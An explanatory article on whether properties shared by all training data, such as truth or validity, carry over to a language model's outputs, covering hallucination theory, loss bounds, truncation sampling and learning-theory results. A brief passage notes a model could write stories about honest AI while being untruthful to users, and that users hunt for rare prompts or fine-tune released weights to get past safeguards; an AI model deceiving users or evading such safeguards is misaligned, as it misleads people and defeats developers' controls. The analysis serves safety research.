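# Can a property present in all training data be guaranteed in a model's outputs?

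## What would it mean to guarantee a property of the training data?

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as text, images or chess games, and then produces new ones. Developers choose the collection, so they can ensure that every example in it has some property, for instance by keeping only true statements or by putting a watermark on every picture. Whether the model's outputs must then share that property is a question in learning theory. It has also become a practical question for people who want to make AI systems safe by choosing their training data.

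One such property is truth. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) built training sets entirely from true film facts in the IMDb database. Each fact was a row of six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They fitted a bigram model to 10,000 rows and used it to generate 10,000 new ones. A bigram model is a simple language model that picks each entry based only on the one before it. The share of generated rows that were false ranged from about 0% to about 50%, rising with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training set.

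The model can produce a falsehood by joining parts of true training rows. Suppose one row puts Timothée Chalamet with Zendaya in *Dune: Part Two*, and another puts Tom Holland with Zendaya in *Spider-Man: No Way Home*. After the entry "Zendaya", the model has no record of who came before her, so it can continue to the Spider-Man film and give Chalamet a part he never played. Modern language models avoid this particular mistake because they look back over thousands of words, but they can still produce falsehoods from true data. Miao and Kearns found the same link between rare facts and false output in larger models that they trained on invented biographies, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that error-free training data can still lead to errors.

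### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. During training, a program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the loss as how "surprised" the model is. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it draws a stop token.

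*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step for the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words. The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Dividing the scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax changes these probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50.

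"Car" gets a tenth of the probability here, and it would get some even if no dog in the training data had ever chased a car, because softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero. Training also discourages probabilities very close to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that the loss grows without limit as the probability of a word that does occur approaches zero, so a model does better by spreading a little probability everywhere. These small probabilities add up over a long text. If each token has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking the property, about 9.5% of 1,000-token documents will break it. A bad token also stays in the sequence and affects everything after it. In the paper's demonstration with an older kind of model, which looks back over four words, one word from outside the familiar patterns was enough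 to turn the rest of the sample into gibberish.

Most practical systems use a partial remedy called truncation sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before one is drawn. Because truncation selects tokens by probability rather than validity, it keeps falsehoods to which the model assigns a high probability and can remove valid words. For example, GPT-2 large assigns a probability of 0.96 to "Trump" after the word "Donald", so a common truncation rule that keeps the top 95% of the probability removes every other next word, including the surnames of other Donalds.

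### The stages of training

Developers train a modern language model in stages, usually with different data for each stage. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict general text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months of computation on billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly through further prediction on example conversations and partly through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards desirable answers and penalises others.

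Developers now often add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, using selected or synthetic documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, also include the phase that teaches a model to handle longer inputs. Fine-tuning is a looser term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, whether by the original developer or by someone else later.

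The stages of training differ greatly in data and time. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of their models' training. This included up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and up to 100 billion more for long inputs. For the larger model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The stages also overlap, since the team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare for post-training.

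Training data usually comes from several stages, so a claim that all of it has some property has to name the stage it covers. A model is also shaped by things other than documents, such as the grades its answers receive during training. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their attempt to train a model only on English text from before 1931. For post-training, they kept to the period by taking questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they used a modern AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the model's answers, and an earlier, smaller version came out of that process talking in listicles.

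### A formal definition

Let X be the set of all outputs that a model could produce, and V the subset that has the property. Training examples come from a probability distribution p. In the theory, the property is universal when p(V) = 1, meaning that a training example has zero probability of falling outside V. The trained model is a second distribution, q, and whether the property is guaranteed in its outputs depends on q(V), the total probability that q gives to members of V. An output is valid if it is in V and a violation otherwise, so the violation rate is 1 − q(V).

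*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) defines validity in this way and contrasts it with coverage, which measures how well q accounts for fresh examples from p. Validity alone is easy to achieve. A model that copies random training documents never produces an invalid output, and neither does one that answers "I don't know" to everything (if that counts as valid). A useful guarantee therefore also requires breadth, meaning that the model can produce much of the range of valid outputs.

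The definition is an idealisation because a real training set is a finite sample from p, and some documents in p may lack a property that every document in the sample has. If 3,000 independently drawn documents all have the property, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 documents from p lack it.

A finite training set also has countless universal properties that nobody intended. For example, no document is longer than the longest one, and none contains a word that is missing from the set. Every document is also, trivially, a member of the set, and a model has to break that property to write anything new. No training method could therefore pass on every universal property and still generalise. A guarantee can only concern a particular property V, and the examples are not labelled with the V the developer had in mind.

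### Three strengths of guarantee

Most models respond to prompts, and which responses are valid depends on the prompt. Kalai and colleagues therefore draw prompts from a distribution μ and give each prompt c its own set of valid responses. We write v(c) for the chance of a violation on prompt c.

A guarantee on average is a proven limit on the mean of v(c) when prompts come from μ, and so resemble the training data. A guarantee on every prompt is a proven limit on v(c) for each c, however unusual. The first is much weaker, since an average of 0.1% still allows a violation every time on one prompt in a thousand. A guarantee after modification is a limit that still holds after someone has trained the model further or steered it, which means altering its internal activations while it generates. Such a guarantee must specify which modifications it covers, because someone who can rewrite all the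 weights can turn the model into any other model of the same design.

An experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) shows how the three differ. The researchers invented a population of people, each with a fixed birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home, and trained a small language model on biographies that always agreed with those records. The model learned to complete statements about these people correctly, even in wordings that the researchers had kept out of that person's training biographies. They measured this performance but did not prove a limit on the errors. Testers could set a statistical limit on the average error rate by drawing prompts at random from the same population and counting the errors.

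That bound would not cover names from outside the population. For those names, the model confidently gave wrong details, though with less confidence than for people in the data, and it began doing so at the same point in training as it began to get the people in the data right. No guarantee could therefore cover every prompt. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the original population collapsed within the first few hundred steps, while it had still learned very little about the new people. The new biographies matched their records just as the old ones had, so the model lost that accuracy without ever being trained on a false sentence.

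### Kinds of property

The simplest kind of property is surface form, such as bold type, a fixed opening phrase, or a watermark (a pattern in word choice or pixels that software can detect). One can check for it without knowing what the output means.

Rules are harder for a model to follow, though often just as easy to check. A chess move is either legal or illegal in a given position, and a formula in the typesetting language LaTeX either compiles or doesn't. Rules are harder to follow because validity can depend on something far back in the sequence, such as a brace that still needs closing. Hanneke and colleagues describe a crude model with a short memory that avoids this problem by never nesting braces and always closing them within a few characters. Its formulas always compile, but it can't write complicated ones.

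Checking whether a statement is true can require information outside the text. "Mia was born on 4 April" and "Mia was born on 5 April" are equally plausible as sentences. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes up a distinction from earlier theory between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model can only learn from observation. Arithmetic is systematic, so a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it never saw in training. Birthdays are arbitrary, and when Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

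The absence of a topic is also a universal property, but it is hard to establish because a developer has to search an enormous dataset for what should not be there. Levine and colleagues filtered their pre-1931 text for anachronisms, yet the smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list New Deal laws, and the later version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such material typically gets in through misdated files and modern introductions to old books. If that happened here, the property never held for all the data. But a prompt can also supply what the data lacked. After a few examples of Python code in the prompt, talkie wrote a tiny but correct Python function, although the language dates from decades after its cutoff.

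Disposition, a tendency such as honesty that shows across many situations, fits the formal definition worst. One output cannot display a tendency, so V would have to be a set of behaviours across many prompts. The property also changes between data and output. A story about an honest AI is text with an honest character in it, but the developer wants a model that tells its users the truth, and a model could write such stories without being truthful to its users. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) add documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data in the hope that the model trained on them will behave well itself.

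### Why the strength of the guarantee matters

Shaping a model through its training data is appealing because people can read the data. Developers can search, filter and rewrite documents before training starts, but they cannot read a model's dispositions directly from its billions of weights. If properties passed reliably from data to outputs, auditing the dataset could replace much of the far harder work of auditing the model.

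How reliably the property must pass from the training data to the outputs depends on who will use the model and for what. For a translation tool that should keep its spelling consistent, a limit on the average rate of inconsistencies is enough. An average is of little use to a company that wants its public chatbot never to explain how to make a nerve agent, because some users will search for the one prompt in a million that works. If the company also releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on documents the company didn't choose, so only a guarantee that covers the model after modification would still hold.

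## Does a low training loss force the property into the outputs?

If every training document has a property, a model can only reach a low loss by putting much of its probability on text with that property. The smaller the gap between its loss and the lowest loss any model could reach, the more probability it must put on such text. For long outputs, the gap must be extremely small to give a useful guarantee, and nobody can measure the gap precisely for natural text.

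### From the loss to a bound

The losses on all the tokens of a document x add up to −log q(x), and the average of that sum over documents from p is the cross-entropy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats.

Cross-entropy is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(p‖q). The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which remains even for a perfect model. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with q when the text comes from p. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only the KL divergence.

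Now suppose that p(V) = 1, so every document that p can produce is valid. The KL divergence is the average, over documents from p, of log(p(x)/q(x)). Turning the fraction over changes the sign, so −KL(p‖q) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)). An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average of q(x)/p(x) under p is just the total probability that q gives to the documents p can produce, and this is at most q(V). Therefore −KL(p‖q) ≤ log q(V), or equivalently:

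KL(p‖q) ≥ log(1/q(V)), and so q(V) ≥ exp(−KL(p‖q)).

Any probability that the model gives to violations is missing from the valid text, and the shortage raises the loss.

The bound applies only when p(V) is exactly 1, which imperfect filtering may not achieve. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a looser bound for other cases, q(V) ≥ exp(−(KL + log 2)/p(V)). If 99% of the data is valid and the model matches p perfectly, 99% of its outputs are valid, but this bound guarantees only about 50%.

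### What the bound certifies

Suppose a model's gap averages 0.01 nats per token. The gaps add up, so a 500-token document has a total gap of 5 nats. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, the bound guarantees only that at least 0.7% of outputs are valid. A 99% guarantee would require a total gap of about 0.01 nats, or 0.00002 nats per token, which is 500 times smaller than the original average.

The bound is tight when the model gives valid outputs the same relative probabilities as p does. For example, a model might put about 1% of its probability at every step on tokens that break the property and divide the rest as p does. Its gap would be about 0.01 nats per token, and only about 0.7% of its 500-token outputs would be valid.

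Most of a real model's gap could come from faults unrelated to the property. If p produces two valid documents equally often, but the model produces one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the gap is 0.51 nats. The bound then guarantees at least 60% validity, even though the model never violates the property. The bound is a worst case, so a model with a gap of 5 nats may still break the property very rarely.

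Even so, the KL bound is stronger than the more familiar argument from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions can differ in the probability of any event. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) points out that the Pinsker argument needs a gap of order ε² to keep violations below ε. For a 1% violation rate, that means a total gap of 0.0002 nats instead of 0.01. The KL bound allows a larger gap because it uses the fact that p gives violations zero probability.

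### Why nobody can read the gap off the loss

The cross-entropy a developer sees includes the entropy of the text, which for natural language is only an estimate. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports that Claude Shannon estimated it at about 1 bit per letter of printed English, and that later work with language models confirmed this. If a token averages four letters, that is about 2.8 nats per token. Certifying 99% validity over 500 tokens would require knowing the entropy to better than one part in 100,000.

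A model's cross-entropy gives only an upper limit on the entropy, so better language models can't show that the gap between the two is small. Showing that requires a lower limit on the entropy. The "true" distribution of natural language is also unclear, as Finlayson, Koller and colleagues note in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023). They use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

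An estimate of the cross-entropy itself can be misleading when it comes from a finite sample. A rare document to which the model gives almost no probability can make the true average enormous without appearing in the sample. Rittler and Chaudhuri note that the true loss can therefore be infinite while the measured loss looks normal. Researchers who generate their own synthetic data can avoid these difficulties because they know p and can calculate the gap.

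### Small risks in long outputs

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so plain sampling can always produce a violation if some sequence of tokens spells one out. In practice, there are exceptions because computers round extremely small numbers to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports such zeros in the output of the small language model Pythia-160M. In 32-bit arithmetic, they occur once a token's score is roughly 100 below the highest one. Rounding therefore excludes a violation only if the model already gives it almost no probability.

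If each token has an independent chance r of violating the property, the chance of at least one violation in T tokens is 1 − (1 − r)^T. When r is 1 in 10,000, that chance is 9.5% over 1,000 tokens and 63% over 10,000. Keeping it to 1% over 1,000 tokens would require r to be about 1 in 100,000.

Real risks are neither equal nor independent. In a short biography, nearly all the risk of a false statement may fall on a few tokens, such as the digits of a birth date. Even without independence, the total risk is at most the sum of the average risks at each step, which here gives a bound of 10% instead of 9.5%.

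A model can score well on individual steps and still fail on almost every complete sequence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column that still has room is a legal move. On a board 1,000 rows high, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. But a complete game takes 7,000 moves, and this model would finish one without an illegal move only about once in 90 billion attempts.

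Training token by token can also make errors grow with length. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study the Hellinger distance between the distribution of a model's whole sequences and the training distribution p. When all the data is valid, this distance is also an upper limit on the violation rate. If the family of models being trained includes one that matches p exactly, more data shrinks the distance whatever the sequence length, provided that the family's complexity is limited. If no model in the family matches p, next-token training can choose one whose squared distance from p is larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that sums per-token losses has this weakness in the worst case. Another method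 avoids it in theory but takes too much computation to be practical.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation sampling can set small probabilities to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (a chosen number, not the training distribution). *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that almost all the truncation rules in use rank the tokens by probability, keep the top of the list and discard the rest.

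Sampling only tokens above a probability threshold removes every violation if the model never underestimates a token's true probability by too much. Suppose the model always gives each token at least 90% of its true probability. The tokens that are possible under p then have a total probability of at least 90% in the model, which leaves at most 10% for all the others together. Keeping only tokens with a model probability above 10% therefore excludes every token that is impossible under p. Finlayson and colleagues prove more generally that if the model underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by at most δ, a threshold of 1 − exp(−δ) or more is enough. If this holds at every step and the prompt is possible under p, the whole output is also possible under p and therefore valid.

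The condition is hard to meet because it covers every token in every context, while the training loss limits only an average. If the model sometimes gives a token half its true probability, the threshold rises to 50%, so at most one token at each step can pass it, and often none will. Developers also can't calculate the right threshold for natural text, since that would require the true probabilities.

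Common settings have no such proof. Top-k with k = 50 keeps 50 tokens even where only one is valid, such as when the next token should give the day someone was born. And if an invalid token ranks above a valid one, no cut-off can remove the invalid token and keep the valid one. Finlayson and colleagues propose a rule that sometimes can. A model's output layer can express only some of the possible distributions over its vocabulary, and the rule identifies which tokens might have got their probability because of that limitation. The proof assumes that training has found the best distribution the layer can express, so it doesn't cover errors from other causes.

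Which tokens a rule keeps also matters more than their probability at a single step suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban compared top-p at 0.95 with min-p, which drops tokens less than 5% as likely as the most likely one. They ran both on 200 school mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, and arranged the random draws so that the two outputs stayed identical until a draw fell among tokens that only one rule allowed. The outputs diverged within 256 tokens for 73% of the pairs, and within 1,024 tokens for 93.5%. So in a long output, the sampler is very likely to draw at least one token that one reasonable cut-off allows and another excludes.

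Stricter cut-offs reduce breadth, because people often use words to which a model assigns a low probability. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and counted the tokens that each cut-off rule would have excluded.

| Rule | Share of human-chosen tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
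| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

Rules with a fixed minimum probability did better than top-p at 0.9 while keeping a similar number of tokens or fewer, but even the best of them excluded about 4% of tokens. If exclusions were independent, a rule with that exclusion rate would make about 98% of human-written 100-token passages impossible to generate. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so the true figure may differ.

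### Prompts that the training distribution never produces

The KL bound is an average over prompts, so it guarantees little about a rare prompt. Suppose the total gap in a model's responses, averaged over prompts, is 0.01 nats, which is enough to guarantee 99% validity overall. A prompt that makes up one in a thousand could still have a gap of 10 nats, for which the bound guarantees only 0.005% validity. For a prompt with probability zero, the loss doesn't constrain the response at all. The training distribution doesn't define what should follow such a prompt, but a user can type it in, and the model will produce a continuation.

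Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with a small transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models. Every string they trained it on, such as "aaabbb", followed two rules: it had equal numbers of a's and b's, and no "a" came after a "b". They then gave the model eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule and checked whether the completed strings obeyed the first. On average over 20 training runs, 43.7% did.

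They also trained two other versions with an extra loss term for prompts of this kind, one on completions with unequal numbers of letters and the other on completions with equal numbers. The first kept the rule in 0% of cases and the second in 83%. Yet the three versions had almost the same loss on ordinary strings: 0.0215 for the original model, 0.0223 for the 0% version and 0.0199 for the 83% version. A developer who looked only at these losses could not have told that one version always broke the rule on these prompts.

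Since the loss doesn't determine what happens there, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the original model's 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) measures the remaining uncertainty by the worst performance among models that fit the training distribution perfectly. This uncertainty is zero for text that the distribution can produce, and grows as inputs move further away. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to at least 99% accuracy on the same bracket-matching task. They found that the random seed could affect which rule a model followed on strings for which the training data didn't determine the answer.

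## Can a learner that sees only valid examples guarantee valid outputs?

A learner that sees only valid examples generally can't guarantee valid outputs, because the examples show part of the valid set but not its boundary. It can make up for this if its family of models includes the true source, if it starts with enough knowledge of what the valid set might be, or if it can ask which outputs are invalid. Three lines of theory describe how much each of these helps, and two of them also show how much breadth the learner gives up for validity.

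### When no model fits the source

A training method chooses from a family of models, such as all the possible weight settings of one network. The KL bound is of little use if every model in the family is far from the training distribution p. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate this with training points from an irregular valid region and a family in which each model samples uniformly from a rectangle. Maximum-likelihood training chooses the smallest rectangle that contains all the training points, because missing even one makes the loss infinite.

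Suppose the valid region is a plus sign whose bars are a tenth as wide as they are long. The smallest rectangle around it is a square, and 81% of that square lies outside the plus sign. More training data doesn't help, since it comes from the same plus sign. A rectangle that covered only one of the bars would contain no invalid points, but it would miss nearly half the data. The learner also can't tell from the data that it has to give up this coverage, because points in the corners of the square could be valid and merely missing from the data.

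Hanneke and colleagues describe a similar problem with text. Suppose a corpus mixes poems by four-year-olds with papers from a mathematics journal, and a model can imitate the style of the papers but not their reasoning. It will write papers with invalid proofs, because the loss rewards it for covering that part of the data. It could avoid invalid proofs by writing only poems, but it can't learn from valid examples alone that its proofs are invalid.

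### Learning with a validity oracle

A validity oracle checks whether a given output is valid, such as a LaTeX compiler or a human reviewer. Hanneke and colleagues ask how many queries a learner needs to find a model that is almost always valid and fits the data nearly as well as the best fully valid model in the family.

The answer depends on whether the learner must return a model from a given family. Take a family in which each model outputs 0 half the time and one other number the rest of the time. The training data contains only zeros, and only one of the other numbers is valid. The data doesn't show which one, so a learner that must return a member of the family has to query the numbers one by one. With a million numbers, this takes about 500,000 queries on average. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with boxes in d dimensions, where the number of queries grows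 exponentially with d, however much valid data the learner has.

A learner that may return something outside the family can simply output 0 every time, which is always valid and covers all the data. The general version of this idea is an algorithm that works in rounds:

1. Fit the model with the lowest loss among those that cannot produce any output the oracle has already rejected.
2. Draw samples from it and query the oracle about each one.
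3. If all the samples are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list of rejected outputs and start again.

If the rounds run out, the algorithm picks one of its earlier models at random. It keeps an output from that model only if a model from a later round could also have produced it, and otherwise substitutes a known valid output. This filter works because two models rarely share many invalid outputs. If they did, the samples from the earlier model would probably have included one of those outputs, and the algorithm would have excluded the later model. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the family, so squaring the size of the family doubles the queries.

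The method is hard to apply to a language model because it needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting model with zero probability on every rejected output, and softmax never assigns an output exactly zero probability. Hanneke and colleagues have a second algorithm for families in which even the best model makes some errors, but they leave open whether it can run in reasonable time. Testing a finished model is much easier, since the oracle only has to check a random sample of its outputs.

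Rittler and Chaudhuri identify two situations in which ensuring validity takes fewer queries. In one, the family contains p itself, and minimising the ordinary log loss is enough, with no queries. A model with a violation rate above ε puts less than 1 − ε of its probability on valid outputs, so the chance that it fits n valid examples at least as well as p does is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a million models in the family, about 1,700 examples are enough to be 95% sure that the best-fitting model has a violation rate of at most 1%.

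A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. By the same calculation, it would need about 1.1 trillion documents, which is impractical. One of its possible settings would also have to reproduce the source exactly.

In the other situation, the valid set has a simple shape, so the learner can estimate its boundary from a modest number of queries and discard any output that falls outside. The number of queries grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the shapes can be, which is 4 for rectangles in the plane. The method also requires that the models with low loss already produce valid outputs a reasonable share of the time.

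### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues also start from error-free data, but they ask how often a model that fits its data well must produce errors. They answer this by comparing generation with an easier task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to decide whether a given output is valid.

Let E be the set of plausible but invalid outputs. Half the items in the Is-It-Valid test are documents from p, which are all valid, and the other half are random members of E. Any generative model q can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts an output if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The violation rate of the model, err, then obeys:

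err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, and |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's outputs that lie above the threshold and the share of documents from p that do.

The proof is short. The two halves of the test have equal weight, so 2·err_iiv is the share of valid documents that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of errors the classifier accepts is at most the probability that the model produces one of them. The share of valid documents the classifier rejects is at most δ more than the probability that the model produces an output at or below the threshold. Such outputs are either errors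 or valid, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding these bounds gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

### Birthdays and facts that occur once

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who does not appear in the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies only the valid items, which makes err_iiv one half. No output lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost identical to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

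How often this happens depends on the share of questions about people who are missing from the data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate that share from the facts that occur exactly once in the data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A training example picked at random would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if its fact occurs nowhere else. The share of examples whose fact occurs once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new.

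Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts and call this share the singleton rate. If 20% of 100 million statements about birthdays are singletons, their theorem implies that a calibrated model gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. They also show that some calibrated learner has an error rate of at most about 20%. With one million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8% because the allowance for chance is larger.

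The bound doesn't explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that a research article's title usually appears in many places, such as other papers, indexes and the authors' own web pages. Few titles appear only once in the training data, so there is no statistical reason for a model to make up references. The cause must be something else, such as the model's limited capacity.

### How a model can escape the bound

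Some models never make errors, which the bound permits when δ is large enough. If every question in the data has an answer, a model that always says "I don't know" has a δ of 1, and the bound falls below zero. For a model that copies random training documents, δ equals the chance that a newly drawn document is not in the training data, which cancels the errors the bound would otherwise require. Kalai and colleagues mention a more useful error-free system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

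Ordinary pretraining rules out these escapes because it pushes δ towards zero. Suppose the model produces outputs above the threshold too often. Multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor, slightly below 1, and raising the rest to keep the total at 1 would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this change, so δ is close to zero once training reaches a minimum, provided the network can represent the change.

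Post-training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore describes base models more closely than finished assistants. But post-training doesn't automatically teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit, so a developer who trains for high scores on them rewards guessing.

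Miao and Kearns tested whether deliberate miscalibration reduces errors. They fine-tuned a small language model, T5-small, on invented biographies, of which about 28% appeared only once. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Calibration got worse, and the rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, while it kept improving in a run without the repetition. For two versions of GPT-2, however, repetition reduced false statements only when it came at the start of training, and then by 8–10%.

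### Valid outputs in the limit

Kalai and colleagues assume that the model must match the source closely. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) drop this requirement in *Language Generation in the Limit* and ask only for new, valid outputs. They study a game with a list of candidate languages, where a language is any infinite set of strings and the list may be infinite. An opponent secretly picks a language K from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string in K eventually appears. After each one, the learner must output a string it hasn't seen. It gets no feedback, and it succeeds if all its outputs from some point on belong to K.

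The learner can produce valid outputs without working out which language K is. Suppose every candidate is an arithmetic progression of whole numbers that either has a first number and runs upwards or runs forever in both directions. After seeing 5 and 8, the learner can't tell whether the step is 1 or 3, or whether the progression has a first number. But 11, 14 and 17 belong to every progression that contains 5 and 8, so it can safely output them. Earlier results by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin imply that no learner can always identify K, even from this simple list of candidates.

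Generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples can fail. If a language listed before K contains all of K and other strings too, no valid example will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead looks for critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. Each critical language therefore lies inside the one before it.

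K eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any language earlier in the list that lacks one of K's strings is ruled out when that string appears, and the earlier languages that remain all contain K. At each step, the learner considers one more language from the list and generates from the last critical language among those considered. Once K is critical and has been considered, that last language is either K or a subset of K, so everything the learner generates is valid.

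This works for every countable list, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the learner cannot detect when its errors have stopped, so a developer can never declare the model safe. If the list is finite, the guarantee is stronger, because every output is valid after a number of examples that is fixed in advance. A developer could use that guarantee only with a finite list that certainly includes the true language and a learner that searches the list in this way. Nobody has such a list for natural text, and ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce a loss instead of comparing candidate languages.

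### The price in breadth

The learner in this game can't determine when it has reached K, so it keeps its outputs valid by moving to smaller and smaller languages. Its outputs can therefore shrink to a vanishing fraction of K. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a generator that produces "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on, which would count as successfully generating English.

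Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that complete breadth and validity are incompatible for any list from which a learner can't identify K. If a generator could produce every unseen string of K and nothing else, a learner could find which strings are not in K by checking which ones the generator can't produce. The learner could then identify K, which is impossible for such a list. The proof requires a way to decide whether the generator can produce a given string, which exists for every generator that works token by token.

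The theorem therefore applies to language models, but its standard is very strict. A model fails if it can produce even one invalid string, however unlikely that string is. A model with plain softmax sampling fails because it can produce every string. The theorem sets no minimum on how often such a model produces invalid strings.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can achieve both validity and complete breadth for every countable list if it also sees strings from outside K, marked as invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training may help for this reason. The survey of the field in *Flood and Harvest* (2026) includes a result that feedback expands what is possible only if it is infinite.

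A learner that sees only valid examples can still achieve partial breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings of K in a fixed order and measure the share of the first n that the learner ever outputs, as n grows. They give an algorithm that always keeps this share above a fixed positive number while eventually producing only valid strings. The best share a learner can guarantee in general is one half, even if it knows K from the start, because the opponent can reveal about every other string before the learner outputs it.

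A share of one half overall can still leave large gaps. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) require good coverage in every sufficiently large region of K, so that covering some topics or styles can't make up for neglecting others. For some lists, no learner that is eventually valid can guarantee any positive share by this measure. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as they do when software represents text as vectors, there may also be no single best learner, because improving coverage for one possible K can worsen it for another.

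These results describe a learner that keeps receiving examples and changing, but developers usually train a model and then release it with fixed weights. Kleinberg and Wei's 2025 paper also considers the language that the learner is generating from at each step. For some lists, that language must repeatedly shrink to an arbitrarily small fraction of K, even if it covers almost all of K at other times. A developer who froze the learner when that fraction was small would have a valid model with very little breadth.

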